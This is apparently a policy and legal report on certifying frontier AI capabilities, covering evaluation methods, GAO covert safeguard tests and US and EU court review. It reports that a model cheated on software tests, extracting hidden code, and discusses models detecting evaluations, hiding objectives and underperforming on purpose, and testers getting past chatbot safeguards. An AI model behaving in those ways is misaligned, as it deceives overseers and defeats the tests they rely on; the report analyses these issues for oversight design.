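Suppose a statute applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. It would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method, but it would under the other two. The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the statute's purpose. If Congress wants to know whether a model can finish long software projects honestly, cheating should count as failure. If it wants to know whether a model can get around security measures, the extraction of hidden code is relevant evidence and should not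 be recorded only as a failure.

METR also has few tasks long enough to test the best models. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. Only five are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A couple of unusually easy or difficult tasks could therefore change the estimate a lot.

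METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not allow fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable basis for an expert opinion, but a statutory evaluator would have to explain why it trusted the developer's figures. METR warns readers against treating its work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

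The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 the Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing developers. The higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do, at least for a user who has the same features. A similar gap on a cyberattack test could determine whether a model reached the market.

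Anthropic has warned that test results may change when evaluators use open-ended instead of multiple-choice questions or reorder the answer options, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Congress would be unwise to write a token limit or particular software into a statute, since either could be out of date within a year. It could instead require the agency to publish its method before testing, including the number of attempts, the tools, the token limit and how it will treat cheating. Congress could also require the agency to test a model with the strongest set-up that a capable attacker could reasonably obtain before finding that the model lacks a capability.

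### What a model can do and what people can do with it

A network attack is unusual because the model can do nearly all the work itself. Making a biological weapon also requires someone to work in a laboratory, and a model that answers written questions well may not help a beginner much with that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that relied on the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

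These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI raised the completion rate, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. At the upper end, AI would have about doubled the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

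The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Such a trial would be hard to complete in the 30 or 60 days the Gottheimer–Lawler bill allows for a review. An agency working to that deadline would mostly have to rely on tests of the model alone, and should not describe them as measurements of what a novice could achieve.

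For cyberattacks too, a high test score does not necessarily lead to actual harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is fair evidence against expecting a disaster soon after every high score, but weaker evidence that the capability is harmless, since the model's safeguards may have worked or criminals may have needed more time. To find an "imminent catastrophic risk" under the FRONTIER Act, an official would need evidence about who could use the model and against which targets, as well as a test score.

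### The GAO tests of safeguards

In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested whether four widely used AI products, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, would help someone plan an attack. GAO randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, an attack with explosives or one on the electrical grid. All four products applied safeguards, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these with common techniques and obtained usable planning information from each product in less than 12 hours. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October but became public on 18 November.

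This is good evidence for a narrow finding that the safeguards on these products could be bypassed in spring 2026. One genuine bypass is enough to show that, so it doesn't matter that GAO tested each product only once. The earlier illustrative clause required safeguards that "prevent" outsiders from using a capability. If it had covered this kind of information, all four products would presumably have failed. A legislature that did not want to ban all four would have to say how much effort a bypass must take.

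GAO's tests do not show how often the safeguards fail or which company's safeguards are best. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline group that tried to plan the same attacks without AI, so it could not measure how much the products had helped (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its remit (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*). This reply is fair as far as the safeguards are concerned, because a product that refuses a request and then grants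 it has failed by its developer's own standard, even if the user could have found the same information in a library.

GAO went further and concluded that malicious actors with these plans "could have caused grave harm". It had assessed whether the information would help with planning but had not tested every instruction. Some of the output contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate those contributions from ChatGPT's. A legal finding about what a model contributed would need records that separate its contributions from those of investigators and outside sources.

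OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI said that Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers, and that Astra refused the requests that had led to three responses falling short of OpenAI's policies. Nobody independent has verified this. Even if accurate, the result would not show how Astra responds when someone changes a request after a refusal, because OpenAI repeated requests that investigators had written for an older model.

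Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations for a similar reason, since people often extract harmful information gradually, as Ryan reports. A certificate for safeguards should therefore rely on testers who can adapt, and should state how hard they tried. For example, an evaluator can support the claim that "ten experienced testers failed to bypass the safeguards in 400 hours", and a legislature can turn it into a standard.

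### Hidden objectives

Behavioural tests have a deeper limitation if the model may conceal something. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states that recent models can detect evaluation and adjust their behaviour in response. An evaluator may therefore see behaviour that does not continue after release.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, namely that models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Evaluators mostly observe what a model does, and a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. Evaluators therefore cannot use a clean record to tell the two apart.

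Passing tests is no evidence against a hidden objective if a model with such an objective would pass every test. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a model has one. After 300 passed tests, or 30,000, the suspicion would still be 5 percent. But if a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1 percent of tests, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests, and passing them all would reduce the suspicion to about a quarter of 1 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on how well models can conceal their objectives, and evaluators do not have a reliable figure for that.

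METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and reported it. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

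The best reply is that regulators in aviation and medicine also work with probabilities and do not demand certainty. A developer can assemble a safety case, a structured argument from test results and other evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft and medical devices fail in better-understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry, and that frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

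Their answer is persuasive for hidden objectives but less so for most of the findings that certification would require. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present, and often adequate for "narrow capability bounds". A success rate below one in ten on a stated network test is one such bound. A model could still underperform deliberately, so the evaluator should try to bring out its best performance, for instance by training a copy on the task. Certification should not extend to the claim that a model has no catastrophic capability of any kind.

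Seth and Sankarapu overstate how often the law requires proof that a model lacks some property. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, one of their main examples, requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law without anyone independently verifying the underlying claim. They checked only 4 of their 21 laws and policy documents against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

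One proposed remedy is to let independent evaluators examine a model's internal activity. They could use probes, which are simple programs that look for patterns in that activity. In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Probes this accurate would be useful as a warning system but would be poor proof of deception. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, they would flag about 97 deceptive responses and about 1,000 honest ones in every 100,000. Researchers can also measure this accuracy only on responses they already know to be deceptive or honest, and a model's real hidden objective might produce different patterns.

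Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that would combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. They do not claim that these methods are ready for compulsory use, and they say that some of the work is not yet practical on the largest models. If the trial fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

Legislators could narrow those claims now by requiring a finding on whether a developer's monitoring and access limits would contain a model even if it had a hidden objective. Evaluators can test that by instructing a model, or a team of people, to try to defeat the controls. The result would depend on how good those attempts were, but the evaluators would not need to know whether the model had a hidden objective or what it was.

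### Findings an evaluator could sign now

| Proposed finding | Could a careful evaluator sign it? |
|---|---|
| This version completed a stated simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Yes |
| It can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access | Yes, on evidence like UK AISI's |
| It succeeds in fewer than one in ten attempts on a stated test | Yes, after 29 straight failures with strong tools and a serious effort to bring out its best performance |
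| It cannot take over a defended network | No, though an evaluator could call this very unlikely for a model that fails at the basic steps |
| Outsiders can bypass its safeguards | Yes, after one genuine bypass |
| Its safeguards are adequate | Only if the law says how much resistance is enough |
| It makes novices much better at producing a biological weapon | Not for the best 2026 models without new evidence |
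| It has no hidden objectives | No |

For Heron, the agency's certificate could read:

> Heron version 2 took over the Agency's test network in 6 of 19 valid attempts, each lasting up to ten hours. The network had forty machines and ran current security software, but no staff were monitoring it. The Agency finds that Heron can take over a network of this kind in at least one in ten attempts. The Agency has not tested Heron against networks monitored by staff.

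Six successes in 19 support the stated rate, as the earlier calculation for Heron showed. Northlake could still argue that real company networks differ from the test network, but it would have to identify a difference that matters. (The section "How courts would review a finding or a refusal" covers how much evidence a court would require.)

A finding like this could support an order to restrict Heron if officials also had evidence of an imminent danger. It could also trigger a duty to add safeguards. Approval before release is harder to support with present tests, but a legislature could make it workable by specifying the test a model must pass and the level of effort to bypass its safeguards that the test must include. If the statute instead required proof that a model was incapable of serious harm, an honest evaluator could not certify any highly capable model. The agency would then have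 to refuse all such models or issue certificates that its own evidence did not support.

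## How courts would review a finding or a refusal

An agency that refuses to certify a valuable model should expect a lawsuit. Suppose that the illustrative approval clause is law, and that on 1 June the Agency refuses to certify Northlake's model, Heron. It finds that Heron took over the test network in 6 of 19 valid attempts, and that two of ten hired testers got past its safeguards. Northlake sues on four grounds. It says the test network was unlike a real company's. It points out that the Agency's January guidance promised five-hour attempts, but the evaluators allowed ten hours. It objects that it never saw the classified part of the evidence. Finally, it argues that forbidding a company to publish a model is censorship.

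### Whether a court would hear the case

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets people sue over "final" agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A refusal to certify Heron easily meets both conditions.

Some findings also meet the conditions for court review. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company wanted to mine peat from a wetland in Minnesota. The Corps formally determined that the land contained "waters of the United States", so the company would need a permit. The government argued that the company should apply for the permit, or start mining and defend itself later. The Supreme Court unanimously let it sue at once. The determination had legal consequences because a finding that the land contained no such waters would have protected the company from government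 enforcement for five years.

In *Bennett*, a wildlife agency's opinion formally only advised another agency on how to run a reservoir. The Court treated the opinion as final because the other agency risked penalties if it ignored the advice. For the same reason, Northlake could probably challenge a finding that bound the Secretary of Commerce, even before the Secretary restricted Heron.

By contrast, courts may be unable to review a purely advisory report under the APA. After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a seat in the House because of how the Commerce Secretary had counted federal employees overseas. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Court held that the Secretary's report to the president was not final, because the president could still have asked for changes. The state could not sue the president under the APA either, because the president is not an "agency". If an evaluator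 merely published a mistaken report on Heron, Northlake might have no claim under the APA, even if half its customers left.

That could change if Congress later attached a consequence to the report. The Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies". In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) that the list affects a protected interest because it both damages a company's reputation and disqualifies it from certain government contracts. A rule barring federal agencies from buying a model with an unfavourable report would probably have the same effect.

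People who think the Agency is too lenient would have more trouble getting into court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax its rules on an abortion drug. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they could not sue because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and could not show that the decisions injured them. A researcher who believed that the Agency had wrongly certified Heron would face the same obstacle. Judges would therefore mostly hear complaints that the Agency had been too strict, which could make its officials more cautious about refusing certification than about granting it.

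### How closely judges would check the facts

Where a statute requires a formal hearing, judges ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings, and they apply much the same standard to the facts in less formal cases. The standard is less demanding than it sounds, since the Supreme Court described it in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Judges do not repeat the capability tests or choose between rival experts.

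Michael Biestek had applied for disability benefits. At his hearing, an expert testified that he could still do certain jobs and that 360,000 of them existed, relying partly on her own surveys. She declined to hand over the surveys because they contained confidential client information. The Court held by six votes to three that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence. An AI evaluator who kept test questions secret, so that developers could not train their models on them, could cite this decision. But Biestek's lawyer could cross-examine the expert, and a court might be less tolerant of such secrecy if Northlake had no one to question.

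A finding based on six successes in 19 attempts, with logs, would easily pass court review. The Agency might win even with the 3 successes in 10, which fell just short of the usual statistical standard of 95 percent confidence, because the law does not require that standard.

An agency must also explain its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court reviewed the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The administration dropped the rule because most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Court overturned the decision, mainly because officials had not considered requiring airbags instead. Under *State Farm*, an agency loses if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

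This is Northlake's best way to pursue its first complaint. If it had sent the Agency results showing that Heron failed on the networks of twenty real companies, and the decision never mentioned them, a judge would probably overturn the refusal. If the Agency had replied that those networks had security staff on duty, which the statute treats as irrelevant, the refusal would probably survive. The reply need only be reasonable, so a judge could uphold it even if they found Northlake's expert more convincing.

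Courts defer even more to an agency's predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, although no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption and said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", rather than simple findings of fact. The Agency might therefore find it easier to defend a forecast that criminals would use Heron against hospitals than a disputed count of successful attempts. However, the Commission had been open about the uncertainties, and an agency that hid them should expect less deference.

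The Court repeated the message in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A lower court had faulted a 3,600-page environmental study of an 88-mile railway in Utah for not adequately covering the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. No justice agreed with the lower court. The majority told judges to accept an agency's choices about how deeply to study a question, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". This would help an agency that had tested Heron on one network instead of five. But the law in that case requires agencies only to study environmental effects, and a judge might review a study more strictly if the agency used it to keep a product off the market.

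Northlake's second complaint, about the five hours, resembles *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids said the FDA had told them they might not need long-term studies, then refused their applications for lacking comparable evidence. The Court unanimously ruled for the FDA on this point, because the guidance had been too loose to contradict the refusals. It also restated that an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider whether people had relied on the old position. The justices sent one issue back to the lower court, which was the FDA's failure to look at marketing plans after calling them critical.

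The Agency's guidance set a precise limit of five hours, so the Agency would have to explain the change or show that it made no difference. If Heron achieved all six successes within five hours, the extra time would not have affected the result. If it achieved four of them later, only two would count. A model with a true success rate of exactly one in ten would achieve at least two successes 58 percent of the time, so the finding would lose most of its support. To avoid such disputes, the Agency would do better to announce each change before testing begins than to keep its guidance vague, because developers would not know how to prepare for tests under vague guidance.

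### How one phrase changes the question

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. The Court left in place the deferential tests for reviewing an agency's factual findings. An agency is therefore much better off if a dispute about its decision concerns fact rather than law, and whoever drafts the statute largely determines which it will be.

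If a statute barred the release of any model that "poses a catastrophic risk", Northlake could accept every test result and still dispute whether the statute covers Heron. It could argue that a model "poses" a risk only if disaster is likely, that a "catastrophe" must involve deaths, and that officials must assess the risk with Heron's safeguards switched on. A judge would decide each point without having to defer to the Agency's engineers.

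Now suppose the statute bars any model that "completes the listed tasks", and the list describes a network and a success rate. Northlake would have to argue about whether the seventh attempt was valid or the security software was current. The Agency wins on those points if its answer is reasonable.

Under the second wording, a model that could shut down a power grid by a method missing from the list would be legal to release until Congress amended the statute. Congress can reduce this problem by stating the harm in the statute and letting the Agency list the tasks. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may give an agency this kind of discretion, and judges then decide its limits and whether the agency has reasoned sensibly within them.

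*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends a similar division. It suggests that specific capability criteria may fit better in regulations, especially if officials must update them often, while general descriptions are more typical of statutes. It adds that developers can challenge a regulation on several grounds that they can't use against a statute, so each update of the list could bring another lawsuit.

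| Wording | What Northlake would dispute | How a judge would decide |
|---|---|---|
| "poses a catastrophic risk" | What the words mean | By the judge's own reading |
| "completes the listed tasks in at least one in ten attempts" | Whether the Agency ran and counted the attempts properly | For the Agency, if its answer is reasonable and explained |
| "completes tasks that the Agency lists by regulation as enabling mass casualties" | Whether a task belongs on the list | By the judge's own reading of the limits, with deference inside them |

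### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Two court rulings in 2026 showed how much a statute's wording matters. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then formally designated the company as one under two different statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C., and got opposite results.

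The statute at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled provisionally for Anthropic on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. She gave final judgment on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read the statute as directed at covert acts, and found that a company does not commit such an act by openly insisting on its contract terms.

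She also found almost no evidence. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. It claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but nothing in the record described how. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model first. The government did not rebut this evidence, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

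Government lawyers asked for the special deference that courts give to expert predictions, in language that goes back to *Baltimore Gas*. Judge Lin replied that even maximum deference could not save a designation that lacked "any articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. She also gave weight to the fact that officials had announced their conclusion before anyone wrote the analysis. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, the memo's author e-mailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

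The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute requires a written determination that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth had signed a statement to that effect, but the file contained no discussion of any such measure. Regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but an official who had been negotiating the disputed contract wrote this one.

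The Washington case was decided under a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the exclusion, largely because Anthropic says it builds such restrictions into Claude. The same judges had "no quarrel" with the California result under the narrower statute.

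Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon had to prove only what the company admitted, which was much easier than proving sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful terms officials disliked. Her objection is strong for AI because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A statute this broad spares officials a dispute over facts only because it hardly distinguishes one company from another. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

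Like Judge Lin, Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington has demanded facts from the Pentagon. On 7 August, he provisionally blocked its designation of WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company. He concluded that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

The Agency's file on Heron, with its logs and its explanation for excluding one attempt, would be far stronger than the Pentagon's memo. A court could still overturn the refusal if the Agency's head had announced it before the tests were finished, or if the statute required officials to consider a limited release and they had not done so.

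### Hearings before or after a halt

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take "liberty, or property, without due process of law". To decide how much process a company is owed, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden a fuller procedure would place on the government.

Northlake would first need an interest that the amendment protects. It clearly has one in a model already on sale. It would have one in a certificate it has never held only if a statute entitled it to the certificate on meeting stated criteria, as drug law does with the word "shall". Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of approval rules negligible, but still advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. After the 2026 rulings, the risks look greater than that, at least for orders that halt a model.

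In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry without first hearing the owner in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), and in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) it let inspectors close dangerous mines at once because a prompt hearing followed. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order also leads to a prompt hearing, so it is probably lawful for the same reason, but the government would have to defend each decision to act without notice.

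The government can't act without notice just by mentioning national security. In *Hesai*, the Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to the Chinese government. Garcia required a "particularized" reason to expect this and found none, partly because Hesai, which makes sensors for cars, was already on the list and knew that the Pentagon was watching it. He contrasted this with an older case in which officials seized a yacht without notice because its owner could have sailed it away. Model weights are even easier to move, so officials would have a good reason to act without notice if they had evidence that a developer would publish its weights on hearing of a halt. They would have little reason to do so with Northlake if it had always kept Heron on its own servers.

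The courts in the Anthropic cases also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to give notice before acting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency and held that it did. Notice would have been useful, because Anthropic could have explained in an afternoon that it has no access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. Hegseth had made a formal finding of urgency under the statute at issue in the Washington case, which may partly explain the difference. The April order in that case also stressed that the country was in an active military conflict.

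Officials also cannot easily excuse the lack of a hearing by arguing that it would have changed nothing. The *Hesai* court refused to assume this, even though the company had not said what evidence it would have offered.

### Secret evidence

Northlake's third complaint depends on *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the order, but had no right to the classified evidence.

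The Agency would therefore have to give Northlake the unclassified logs, the description of the network and the testers' report. It could withhold details of the unpublished flaw in water-pump software that the NSA had used in another test. If that secret test decided the outcome, Northlake could not point out mistakes in its setup. A judge might read the classified file in private, but without a Northlake engineer to explain what was missing.

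The simplest solution is for the Agency to base its decision on the open tests whenever they are sufficient. When they are not, a statute could let experts with security clearances examine the secret evidence on the developer's behalf. Some developers already have suitable staff. Anthropic, for example, received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### Whether refusing release restrains speech

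A law that makes people get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and American courts presume such laws unconstitutional. Northlake would argue that Heron produces text, that its engineers chose how Heron answers, and that customers have a right to read the answers. It would cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a mathematician wanted to publish encryption software without the export licence the government required. A trial court and then an appeals panel held that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was protected speech.

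The government would answer that nobody reads a model's weights, and that it objects to Heron's effects on networks, not to any message it conveys. Mark and Scher, who support approval rules, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it protects both, they expect courts to treat approval rules as an "administrative" restraint, which is lawful with enough procedural safeguards. They consider a ban on publishing AI research a "classic" restraint, which is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

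Their account relies too heavily on *Bernstein*. They say the appeals court denied protection to object code, the version of a program that only machines read, which is the closest analogy to weights. In fact, the panel left that question open, and the full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a ruling.

Other courts have mostly looked at what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban concerned the program's function. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Neither case concerned model weights, and a higher court could rule differently.

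The government's argument is also stronger for taking over a network, which is an act even if the model writes text to do it, than for explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, which consists entirely of text. A refusal based on a model's ability to give that explanation would be closer to the government's attempt in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked that article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

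Congress could reduce the risk by copying the safeguards that the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to make a ban last, and bear the burden of proof there. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to these safeguards because it requires officials to persuade a judge. The Gottheimer–Lawler deadline provides for a quick decision. An approval rule with no effective deadline would be the easiest to challenge in court.

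A developer can also make a different speech claim, that officials used a neutral rule to punish it for criticising them. Judge Lin found that this had happened to Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit found no link between Anthropic's criticism and its exclusion, which it attributed to the contract dispute. An agency that gave every developer the same published test would find this claim much easier to rebut.

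### Review in the European Union

Northlake could ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision that classified or restricted Heron, but would have to do so within about two months. As in *Franklin*, it probably could not challenge a preliminary step, such as an alert from the scientific panel.

EU judges interpret legislation for themselves, as American judges now do, but they review complex technical assessments only for "manifest error". This test is stricter than it sounds. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it can support the conclusion. The Commission lost that case because its forecast of how a merged packaging company would behave was too speculative.

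In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court also held a Commission decision invalid, partly because the advisory group behind it lacked the technical knowledge to judge. The Commission had refused to let a university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, on the group's advice that a European one was equivalent. A developer could use this precedent against evaluators who had never tested a frontier model.

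Courts have given the Commission and the Council more leeway when they act to prevent harm. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. Officials could depart from their scientists' advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, and they did not have to wait for proof of harm. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Repeated takeovers of a test network would probably meet this standard, but a general worry about what large models might do would not.

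A court can still annul a decision over a single technical error. The Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled as a powder. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the expert committee had used the wrong particle density to calculate how far dust had overloaded rats' lungs in a key study. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. A court could annul a finding about an AI model on similar grounds if the evaluator had left a password in a file and counted the attempt anyway.

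EU law restricts secret evidence more tightly than *Ralls* does. In the second *Kadi* judgment (2013), which concerned a man on a terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that officials may withhold evidence from the person concerned for security reasons, but not from the judges. If officials refuse to show it to the court, the court must decide without it.

Neither system is fast enough for a product that its developer replaces every few months. Hesai sued in May 2024 and won in August 2026, and the court then sent the matter back to the Pentagon. Even Anthropic's expedited case in Washington took more than six months. In the EU, a lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision it challenges. A developer that overturns an order to halt its model can start selling it again, but one that overturns a refusal usually gets only a new decision from the same agency. By then, Northlake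 would probably want a certificate for Heron's successor.

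## Who may hold the power, and how independent they can be

A court can also strike down a certification scheme because Congress gave the power to the wrong body, even if the evidence about the model is good. In the United States, Congress may give an agency broad discretion, but it may not let a private company govern other people. Officials who make binding decisions must answer to the president. This last limit causes the most trouble because supporters of certification usually want an expert evaluator that politicians can't pressure.

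### How specific an AI statute must be

Congress may not hand over its power to legislate, but it may let officials work out the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle", the test from the 1928 tariff case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how easily a statute can pass this test. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay a share of their revenue into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share each quarter. The share was 25.2 percent in early 2022, and the statute sets no maximum percentage.

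Six of the nine justices upheld the scheme. They asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The statute required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, and the Court read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The statute also limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already common in American homes.

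The challengers objected that by calling the subsidised service "evolving", the statute let the FCC redefine it at will. The Court replied that a programme limited to landlines would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC could change the services without changing the criteria. This part of the decision is probably the most useful for AI, because Congress could tell an agency to keep an evolving list of dangerous capabilities as long as the statute fixed the criteria for adding to it.

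The Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain oil shipments but didn't say when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the general aim of economic recovery. The Court has since accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

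Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical question. A power over every frontier model is closer to the first case. A clause that let the Agency forbid the release of any model "as it sees fit" would resemble the 1935 oil statute, and courts would probably strike it down. Courts would probably uphold a ban on models that pose "an unreasonable risk to public safety", since the Supreme Court has upheld air quality standards set at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, should survive too, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by its size and causes. The illustrative Heron clause, with its one-in-ten success rate, is far more specific than it needs to be.

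Congress still has good reasons to be specific. Judges now interpret vague words for themselves, and the nondelegation doctrine could become stricter. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and in 2019 four signalled support for reviving the doctrine.

### What a private body may do

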